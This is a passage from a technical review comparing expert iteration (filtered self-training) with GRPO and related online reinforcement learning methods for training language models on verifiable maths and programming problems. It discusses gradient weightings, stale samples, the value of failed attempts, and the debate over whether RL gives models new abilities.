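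If all four programs fail or all four pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group gives no signal. This happens in 32% of groups for a problem that the model solves 25% of the time, 66% at a success rate of 90%, and 96% at a success rate of 1%. Expert iteration still trains on a group in which every attempt passes.

GRPO usually limits how far training changes the model in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by about 20% since the token was sampled, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference model.

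### What the first training step has in common

Let s be the model's chance of solving problem x, and let ∇ stand for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises a quantity fastest. Since ∇ log p equals ∇p/p,

∇s = Σ p(y | x) · r(x, y) · ∇ log p(y | x)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers. One can estimate it by sampling N answers, adding up ∇ log p for the correct ones and dividing by N. Fine-tuning on every correct sample begins with this same step, so it initially raises the expected success rate.

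Dividing by the number of correct samples instead gives every solved problem equal weight. The average of ∇ log p over correct answers is ∇s/s, the gradient of log s, where s is the success rate. The expectation-maximisation derivation of ReST-EM also has log s as its objective. The factor 1/s favours hard problems, since it is 100 at a success rate of 1% and 2 at 50%.

With few samples the effect is weaker, because a hard problem often has no correct answer to learn from. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the average weight with N samples is (1 − (1 − s)^N)/s, which never exceeds N. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive a more general formula that also covers GRPO. For eight samples per problem, it gives these weights on ∇s:

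| Success rate | Keep every correct sample | Equal weight per solved problem | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 1 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, because the learning rate sets the overall scale. GRPO favours very easy and very hard problems equally. With very large groups its weight would approach 1/√(s(1 − s)), or about 10 at both ends of the table, but with groups of eight the preference is mild. Keeping every correct sample gives a constant weight but still has the bias towards easy problems described earlier.

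GRPO trains on failures, but they do not appear in the formula for ∇s. This is because the probabilities of a model's answers always add up to 1, which makes the average of ∇ log p over all of them zero. Subtracting the group mean therefore does not change the average direction of training and mainly reduces noise. If a model always solves a problem, but in many different ways, fine-tuning on eight of its solutions makes those eight more likely at the expense of others that are just as good, whereas GRPO does not change the model. Over many updates, the fine-tuned model's solutions could become less varied.

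Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these weightings to the plain success rate. On a single problem they all have the same best solution, and a flexible enough model could reach 100% on every problem under any of them. Real training stops well short of 100%, so the choice of weighting may still matter. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained two Qwen3 models on about 50,000 mathematics problems and compared GRPO with a version that approximates the log objective by dividing by the group mean instead of the standard deviation. This version matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. In seven of eight comparisons, its pass@k was higher than that of both GRPO and the original model. Yang used the same weighting for Verus programs. Under it, a single success in eight attempts counts eight times as much as it would after dividing by all eight.

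### When the samples grow stale

These results apply only to the first step, when the model being trained is still the one that produced the samples. In the earlier example, the model writes a correct loop with probability 0.2 and a correct one-line program with probability 0.1. If training raises both probabilities to 0.3, fresh samples would contain equal numbers of the two programs, but the stored set would still contain two loops for every one-line program. Training on the stored set would then pull the model back towards the old two-to-one ratio.

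Importance weights can correct this. Each sample's weight is its current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled, which here is 1.5 for a loop and 3 for a one-liner. But reweighting cannot add a solution that the old model never generated, and very large weights make training unstable.

Training on stored failures is riskier than training on stored successes. An example changes the model less as its answer becomes more likely, so its effect fades as the model learns a correct answer but stays strong as the model unlearns a wrong one. With fresh sampling, the model stops producing a wrong answer once it has become unlikely, but a stored set keeps that answer in the training data.

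This may help to explain a result from outside language modelling. *HexIt* (2026) trains a model to divide solid shapes into blocks, and improves it by having it imitate its own accepted attempts. PPO, GRPO and a related method all made the same starting model worse. Each iteration allowed up to 1,000 updates on 1,024 stored attempts, and PPO and GRPO collapsed without an extra safeguard that stopped training when the model had changed too much. With the safeguard, training stopped after only 20 updates, but the model still lost at least a third of its successes by the third iteration. The test was small and began from a single trained model. Its reward also gave credit for partial progress, so staleness may not be the only cause.

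Online methods also train on somewhat outdated rollouts. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) notes that most training systems use rollouts from several updates earlier. With looser clipping, models still learned well from much older rollouts early in training, but training later became unstable.

### The same problems and the same checker

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares GRPO with RFT on identical training problems. Both methods trained a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights) on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The problems are calculations on lists of integers. One problem, slightly shortened, is to take the multiples of 8 between 3 and 51, square them, reverse the digits of each result and report the lower of the two middle values. The answer is 652, and a program can check it exactly.

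There were three sets of training problems, based on eight attempts by the untrained model:

- Easy contains 100 problems that the model solved at least six times.
- Mixed contains 33 easy problems, 33 of medium difficulty and 34 hard ones, which the model solved at most once.
- Curated contains the 73 problems from Mixed on which the model had at least one success and one failure.

For RFT, the untrained model answered each problem 192 times. RFT then trained on every distinct correct answer for several passes. GRPO ran for 300 steps and sampled eight new answers to each of eight problems at every step. Each method sampled 19,200 answers on Easy and the same number on Mixed. On Curated, RFT sampled 14,016 and GRPO sampled 19,200. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each RFT version, but ran GRPO with a single recipe taken largely from earlier work.

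The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems, as the mean and standard deviation of three training runs.

| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 ± 1.1 | 74.3 ± 3.9 | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) |
| Mixed | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 78.8 ± 0.5 | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) |
| Curated | 66.9 ± 1.1 | 77.8 ± 1.7 | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) |

GRPO's lead is similar on all three sets, so its extra rollouts on Curated probably don't explain the result there. Chaudhry registered the Curated comparison before training and added the other two after seeing the test results.

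Training with GRPO also led to longer answers, and any answer that reached the limit of 4,352 tokens counted as wrong. On Curated, this happened to 7.6% of GRPO's test answers and 3.1% of RFT's. Even if every truncated RFT answer had been right and every truncated GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points across the three sets. On a separate test with longer calculations and wider ranges of numbers, the limit cut off between 20% and 55% of GRPO's answers, which is too many to draw a conclusion from that test.

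The main weakness of the comparison is the RFT baseline, which hardly improved on the untrained model's score of 67.3%. GRPO's lead over RFT is therefore about as large as its whole gain over the untrained model. ReST-EM gained around six points on each of its tasks. RFT did help when the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, raising accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. But a GRPO run that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3% on the same measure, so much of RFT's gain may have come from better formatting.

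### How much fresh samples help

Chaudhry also ran three rounds of RFT on the Curated problems, with 64 samples per problem in each round. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the 10.9-point gap with GRPO. GRPO still led by 7.7 points (3.7 to 11.7).

The 30% figure is rough. The 95% interval for the 3.2-point gain is 0.2 to 6.2 points, or 2% to 57% of the gap, without accounting for uncertainty in the gap itself. Repeating an evaluation on a different machine changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points. When Chaudhry doubled the length limit at test time, GRPO's lead grew to 15.0 points over single-round RFT and 11.9 points over repeated RFT, so repetition closed only about a fifth of the gap.

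The gain was not purely an effect of fresh samples, because repeated RFT also made more updates and trained on more correct answers. However, the experiment may understate how much fresh samples can help. Repeated RFT refreshed its data only twice, since the first of its three rounds reused samples from the untrained model, whereas GRPO drew new samples at each of its 300 steps.

Xiong and colleagues tested filtered fine-tuning with much more frequent sampling. In each iteration, the current model generated four answers to each of 1,024 problems, drawn from a pool of about 860,000. Their RAFT baseline trained only on the correct answers. RAFT++ added importance weights and clipping to correct for changes in the model during an iteration. Reinforce, an older and simpler online method, gave each correct answer a reward of +1 and each wrong answer −1, without comparing answers with each other.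 The table gives average percentage accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models without training on failed answers. For Qwen, correcting for stale samples added 3.8 points, far more than the remaining 0.2-point difference from GRPO. Clipping was essential to this correction, because importance weights alone did worse than plain RAFT.

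These results are compatible with Chaudhry's. Fine-tuning for several passes on old answers to at most 100 problems gives a model much more opportunity to memorise than fine-tuning on new answers from a huge pool. *DeepSeekMath* compared ordinary RFT with a version that kept sampling from the current model. The two did about equally well early in training, but the online version was clearly better later, which is what one would expect if stored samples become less useful as the model changes. The missing experiment is filtered fine-tuning on Chaudhry's problems with new samples at every step.

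### How much data selection helps

GRPO's advantage might come from concentrating on problems of intermediate difficulty, since it ignores problems whose sampled answers all get the same result. Chaudhry built the Curated set to test this and predicted that it would give RFT most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower on Curated than on Mixed (5.2 lower to no difference), though this gap is too close to the variation between machines to show that curation did harm.

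Curation made little difference to GRPO either, which scored 1.0 point lower with it. GRPO's own filter already served the same purpose and adapted as the model improved. On the Mixed problems, the share of groups without any signal rose from 26–29% at the start of training to 61–70% at the end.

But RFT kept every correct answer, so easy problems still dominated the training data. Hard problems made up 34% of the Mixed set but supplied only 595 of its 7,961 training examples, or 7%. On hard test problems, the RFT models scored 23% to 30%, no better than the untrained model's 29%, while the GRPO models scored 41% to 58%. Capping the number of solutions per problem might have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry did not test this.

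Xiong and colleagues started from Reinforce and changed one feature at a time. Removing problems on which every answer was wrong helped most, while dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. When every answer is wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of all of them without any indication of what would be better. Expert iteration skips these problems automatically, so GRPO has this advantage over Reinforce but not over expert iteration.

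### What failures add

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations and ended slightly behind. By then its outputs had become much less random, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that it was no longer exploring enough different solutions. This fits the earlier point that training on successes alone favours whichever correct answers the model happened to sample. On Llama, they raised the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, which allowed the probabilities of unlikely tokens to rise further. The outputs stayed more varied and RAFT++ did better late in training. Raising the limit may therefore provide at least part of the benefit of training on failures.

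Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* They trained three small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, using ordinary GRPO and a version that set all negative advantages to zero, which removes the failures but keeps the fresh samples. The table gives average percentage accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

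| Model | GRPO | GRPO without negative advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 20.1 | 19.8 |

Failures mattered most for the smallest model. Without them, it collapsed within 20 steps into giving very short answers and ended below its original score of 19.8%. The two larger models did not collapse, though their answers gradually became shorter.

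The reward may have contributed to the collapse. It gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 points for following the required format. If all eight answers are wrong but one has the right format, dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer the same advantage a single correct answer would get. Even without negative advantages, the model still learns to imitate the well-formatted mistake. The RAFT version in this experiment also learned from wrong answers, because it trained on the highest-scoring answer even when none was correct. It reduced the smallest model's score to 8.7%. A strict pass-or-fail filter would have discarded these answers, so expert iteration might have been more stable.

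In the code-verifier experiments described earlier, Venkatkrishna and colleagues also found that wrong verdicts helped at every model size. Together with the mathematics results, this suggests that failures often help, but that how much they help depends heavily on the model and the reward. Chaudhry's experiment cannot show how much failures contributed to the remaining 70% of the gap, because GRPO also refreshed its samples more often, used a higher learning rate and had more rollouts.

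### One attempt or thirty-two

*ProofOptimizer* compares the two approaches at shortening Lean proofs. It starts with a 7-billion-parameter model that has had two rounds of expert iteration, then trains one version with a third round and another with online reinforcement learning instead.

In each round of expert iteration, the model wrote four simplifications of every proof. The shortest valid one went into the training data if it removed at least 20% of the original length. The online version used groups of eight simplifications, each with a reward equal to the share of the length it removed. It subtracted the group mean from each reward, as GRPO does, but did not divide by the standard deviation.

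The table shows the average percentage reduction in proof length from one attempt and from the best of 32. An invalid proof counts as no reduction.

| Version | miniF2F, 1 / 32 attempts | PutnamBench, 1 / 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| After two rounds | 45.1 / 70.6 | 6.9 / 24.7 |
| After a third round | 49.0 / 72.3 | 8.2 / 26.3 |
| After online reinforcement learning | 63.6 / 70.9 | 14.9 / 21.1 |

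Online reinforcement learning did far better than expert iteration with one attempt per problem, but worse with 32. Reinforcement learning left the 32-attempt result almost unchanged on miniF2F but lowered it by 3.6 points on PutnamBench, where the proofs are longer. The online model's attempts had evidently become more alike, so extra attempts added less.

The difference may come from what each method selects for, not only from the use of fresh samples or failed attempts. The online reward reflects the average attempt, as does the one-attempt score. Expert iteration trains on the best of four attempts and ignores small improvements, which is closer to what the 32-attempt score measures. An online method that rewarded only the best answer in each group might lose less variety.

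Chaudhry did not find the same trade-off. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the GRPO models solved about 96%, the single-round RFT models 94% to 96% and the untrained model 98%. All these scores are close to the maximum, so an advantage for RFT would have been hard to detect.

*ProofOptimizer* used the expert-iteration model for its main search, which tries at each step to shorten the shortest proof found so far. The search made 64 attempts per proof in each of the first six steps and 1,024 in each of the last two, and it cut the average length of the miniF2F proofs from 334 tokens to 75.

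## What online reinforcement learning does to easy and hard problems

Average accuracy does not show which problems a training method helps. Several research groups have tracked individual problems through training with GRPO and similar online methods, using known answers and unit tests as checkers, as expert iteration does. Their results are indirect evidence about expert iteration. Neither method learns from a problem when every attempt fails, but GRPO learns from other failures and constantly resamples, so it could still treat hard problems differently.

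GRPO also samples fewer answers per problem at a time than ReST-EM did, so each group is more likely to miss a rare success. Expert iteration might therefore handle rare successes better, at least within a single round.

### Measuring the same problem twice

If researchers group problems by success rate before training and then track each group, the hardest problems can seem to improve and the easiest to get worse even if the model hasn't changed. This happens because the initial success rate is only an estimate from several sampled answers. Suppose a model solves each of 1,000 problems exactly half the time, and researchers sample eight answers to each. By chance, about 35 problems will have at most one success, and about 35 will have at least seven. In a new set of samples, both groups will average about 50%, so the first will seem to have improved greatly and the second to have got much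 worse, without any training. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs in any group of problems that researchers select for extreme scores.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows that one wrong answer is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. It identifies 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards, when the model always chose its most likely next token. With random sampling, the untrained model solved these problems 23.5% of the time, and solved each one at least once in 64 attempts.

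More samples per problem reduce the error. Researchers can also remove the bias by grouping the problems using one set of samples and measuring their starting accuracy with another. A control without training, like the one Xu and colleagues used, shows how many problems appear to change anyway.

### Where the gains fall

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, sampled 256 answers per question from two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. They used the MATH training questions and 500 test questions. The smaller model's average accuracy rose by 36.6 percentage points on training questions it had originally answered correctly 65 to 128 times, and by 24.7 points on those with 17 to 64 correct answers. It rose by only 0.6 points on questions with one to four correct answers, and by 0.5 points on those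 with none.

On the test set, 65 of the 78 questions in the group with 65 to 128 correct answers moved up a group, and only one moved down. Of the 18 questions with one to four correct answers, 11 stayed in the same group and three dropped to zero. Kim and colleagues conclude that training improves performance on the easier questions at the expense of the hardest.

The gains on easier questions are far too large to be noise, but the losses are doubtful. If the true success rates of those 18 questions were spread evenly between 1 and 4 in 256, about 14% of them would drop to zero by chance in a fresh set of answers. That is two or three questions, and Kim and colleagues saw three. The total number of test questions with no correct answer rose only from 14 to 15. A safer conclusion is that success rates on the hardest questions did not rise as they did on the easier ones.

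Their explanation for the losses is still plausible. When a batch contains one hard question and several easier ones, the hard one usually produces only failures, so the easier ones determine the update. That update may incidentally make the rare correct answer to the hard question rarer. The models' final answers also became less varied at every level of difficulty, so the model may have settled on a wrong answer to some hard questions, much as Hammond and Adam-Day's solo verifier became consistently wrong about some programs.

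Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, found a similar concentration of gains when they trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH with GRPO. They compared each problem's accuracy before and after training, using 64 answers per problem and five random seeds. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the largest gain was about 45 points on the training problems, at an initial accuracy of 40%, and about 35 points on the test problems, at an initial accuracy of around 60%. Sixty-four answers give a standard error of about 6 points, so regression to the mean cannot explain gains of this size.

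This comparison is more informative than the ordinary train-test gap, which can also reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets. Among problems that started at 40%, those in the training set gained at least 10 points more than those in the test set. Gains generalised best on problems that the model already solved most of the time, and a majority vote over several answers would have been right on many of these before training. Only two problems in the training sample and no test problems went from unsolved to solved.

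Qin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini check whether each solution followed a valid plan and executed it correctly. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, usually had a valid plan, and GRPO mainly reduced mistakes in execution. Some of those mistakes depended on irrelevant wording. On one problem, the original model's chance of success changed depending on whether it wrote "unit" or "block".

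The choice of training problems can also matter. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) compares several selections for a 7-billion-parameter model that started at 62.2% on AIME 2024. Training on all 49,000 problems raised this to 63.3%, while training on the 2,200 that the model had solved at most 6 times in 16 attempts raised it to 65.9%. These problems were hard but mostly not impossible for the model, so the result is compatible with gains in the middle range of difficulty.

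### Filtered self-training on the same questions

Kim and colleagues also ran essentially one round of expert iteration, fine-tuning the original model on up to eight of its own correct answers to each training question. They also fine-tuned the original model separately on correct answers from the version trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the train-test gap in percentage points.

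| Version | 1.5B, training | 1.5B, test | 1.5B, gap | 3B, training | 3B, test | 3B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.0 | 62.6 | 1.4 | 59.3 | 54.9 | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuned on its own answers | 74.7 | 63.4 | 11.3 | 73.6 | 58.7 | 14.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.9 | 74.8 | 6.1 | 67.9 | 63.6 | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the trained version's answers | 80.5 | 74.2 | 6.3 | 73.6 | 64.5 | 9.1 |

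Fine-tuning each model on its own answers improved accuracy much more on the training questions than on the test questions, as later rounds of ReST-EM did on APPS. Reinforcement learning led to better test accuracy and a much smaller gap between the two. But fine-tuning did almost as well as reinforcement learning, or slightly better, when the answers came from the model trained with reinforcement learning. Wider coverage is unlikely to explain this, because the original 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved 97.2% of the training questions at least once in 256 attempts. The answers were probably better to learn from. This is a reason to expect more from later rounds of expert iteration, which sample from an improved model, though Kim and colleagues tried only one round.

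Another of their experiments suggests that training can hurt performance on hard questions even without GRPO's use of failed answers. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's correct answers, using only questions that the small model could already solve at least once. Of the 18 test questions with one to four correct answers before this training, seven dropped to zero. By the estimate above, seven or more would drop to zero by chance only about 1% of the time. Expert iteration also trains only on correct answers, so it may carry a similar risk.

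### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also score higher simply by finishing more of its answers. Tests limit the length of an answer, and one that reaches the limit without a result counts as wrong. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separates this effect from better reasoning in 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each had been trained with reinforcement learning from a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. Yang sampled eight answers per problem from both versions, on physics and mathematics, and split each change in accuracy into three parts:

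- Finishing is the change that comes from completing more or fewer answers within the limit.
- Reliability is the change that comes from being right more or less often in completed answers.
- Reach is the accuracy gained on problems where the starting model completed all eight answers and got them all wrong, minus the accuracy lost on problems where the trained model did so.

Suppose, in an invented example where reach contributes nothing, that the starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, so its accuracy is 42%. After training, it finishes 80% and gets 75% of those right, so its accuracy is 60%. Of the 18-point gain, finishing accounts for 15 points (0.20 × 0.75) and reliability for 3 (0.60 × 0.05).

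The subtraction in the definition of reach corrects for luck. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, there were 128 cases in which a trained model solved a physics problem that its starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts, and 153 cases of the reverse. Yang also checked 121 of the trained models' apparent wins by drawing 56 more answers per problem from the starting models, which solved 87 of the 121.

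At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. To test the starting models with more tokens, Yang used four of the eight answers to pick problems on which training had helped, and the other four to measure accuracy on those problems. On problems picked at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models scored 44% at that limit and 80% with 64,000 tokens. The trained models scored 68% at the 4,000-token limit.

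Sixteen of the trained models came from starting models that already finished at least 93% of their physics answers within the length limit used in training. Reliability rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points, while finishing added only 0.2 points. Reach was at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four problem sets.

This result depends partly on how reach is defined. A later success does not count as reach if the starting model never found the right answer but hit its length limit at least once. Such problems accounted for between a tenth and a third of the gain. The main physics set contained only problems that another model could sometimes solve, which limits how much reach it could show, but an unfiltered set gave a similar result. Yang did not test programming.

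Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems. Its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%, but it did not improve on 293 other hard problems or on the held-out set. Gains from training on hard problems may therefore not extend to other problems.

### The dispute over new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. Their trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of quantitative problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more than the trained version when each had 128 attempts.

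They found the same pattern in code with one of their models, which had trained on 12,000 programming problems with unit tests. In one part of LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems, the original and trained versions both solved 19 problems, only the original solved another four, and only the trained version solved another one. A split of four to one could easily be luck, but it does not suggest that training extended the range of problems the model could solve.

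Yue and colleagues also followed one GRPO run that trained on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and was tested on 821 others. The table gives percentages, and the train-test gap is in percentage points.

| Training steps | pass@1, training | pass@1, test | Gap | pass@256, training | pass@256, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | −0.3 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 1.0 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
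| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 6.5 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 14.2 | 64.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on test problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps added 16.4 points of training accuracy but only 3.2 points of test accuracy, and test pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. Stopping early would have kept most of the benefit. A few rounds of expert iteration may likewise do less harm than a long online run, and ReST-EM improved pass@k at every k that Singh and colleagues tested.

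*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) supports the view that the abilities are already present. It uses extra computation to sample better answers from untrained models, and this nearly matches GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on mathematics problems. The tests also included HumanEval's programming problems.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives the original model credit for lucky answers. They counted an answer as correct only if another language model also judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of the original on mathematics for up to 1,024 attempts.

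Luck is unlikely to explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, however. They read the original model's correct answers to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems. The original models also overtook the trained ones on programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

The clearest example of reinforcement learning extending what a model can solve comes from programming. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned a puzzle game into a programming language that no model could have seen before. In one family of problems, the program must accept a coloured tape only if it contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of these problems, even with 128 attempts at each. After training on 742 of them, it solved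 all the test problems.

Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress because every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues began instead with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. After about 100 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, but this was enough to switch to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. In separate tests on programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models did well on harder versions and new combinations of familiar skills, but poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

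Help from a stronger model can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran three rounds of training on five models. In each round, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then trained it with GRPO. Summed across the five models, there were 538 test problems that the original models had not solved in 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable. Their totals imply that 38 problems went from solved to unsolved. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points.

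A gain of 226 against a loss of 38 is far more than chance would produce, but some of the gain may come from finishing answers or formatting them correctly. One of the original models, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, got only 15.2% of the MATH test questions right on its first attempt, whereas Yang's smaller reasoning models were right on 85% to 91% of the MATH answers they finished.

### Why the studies disagree

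Part of the disagreement is about what counts as unsolvable. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 0.8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, 23% in 256 and 64% in 1,024. If training raises its success rate to 20%, researchers who test it with eight attempts will probably conclude that it gained a new ability, while those who use 1,024 will probably conclude that it could already solve the problem. The improvement is just as useful to anyone who can make only a few attempts.

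The task and the starting model also matter. Models that know a lot of mathematics have less to discover in school and competition problems than in an unfamiliar programming language. Wang and colleagues' model for writing formal specifications, which gained many more problems than it lost, also started with low accuracy. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) reports newly solved mathematics problems, but its method was designed to explore answers that the original model would rarely give. The dispute hardly arises in code validation, because even tossing a coin gives an almost perfect pass@k.

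Training length alone does not explain the difference. Sun and colleagues' model needed about 550 steps before it improved, whereas the pass@256 of Yue and colleagues' model fell over 450 steps. Across Yang's models, the number of training steps was almost unrelated to how many new problems they solved reliably.

The reward may matter more, especially for expert iteration. In both of the clearest code examples, the specifications and the puzzle language, partly successful attempts earned some reward. Plain expert iteration, with its pass-or-fail filter, would probably have stalled on the puzzle language just as ordinary GRPO did. A filter that accepted programs passing some of the tests at first and then became stricter might prevent this, but it would train the model on wrong programs in the early rounds.
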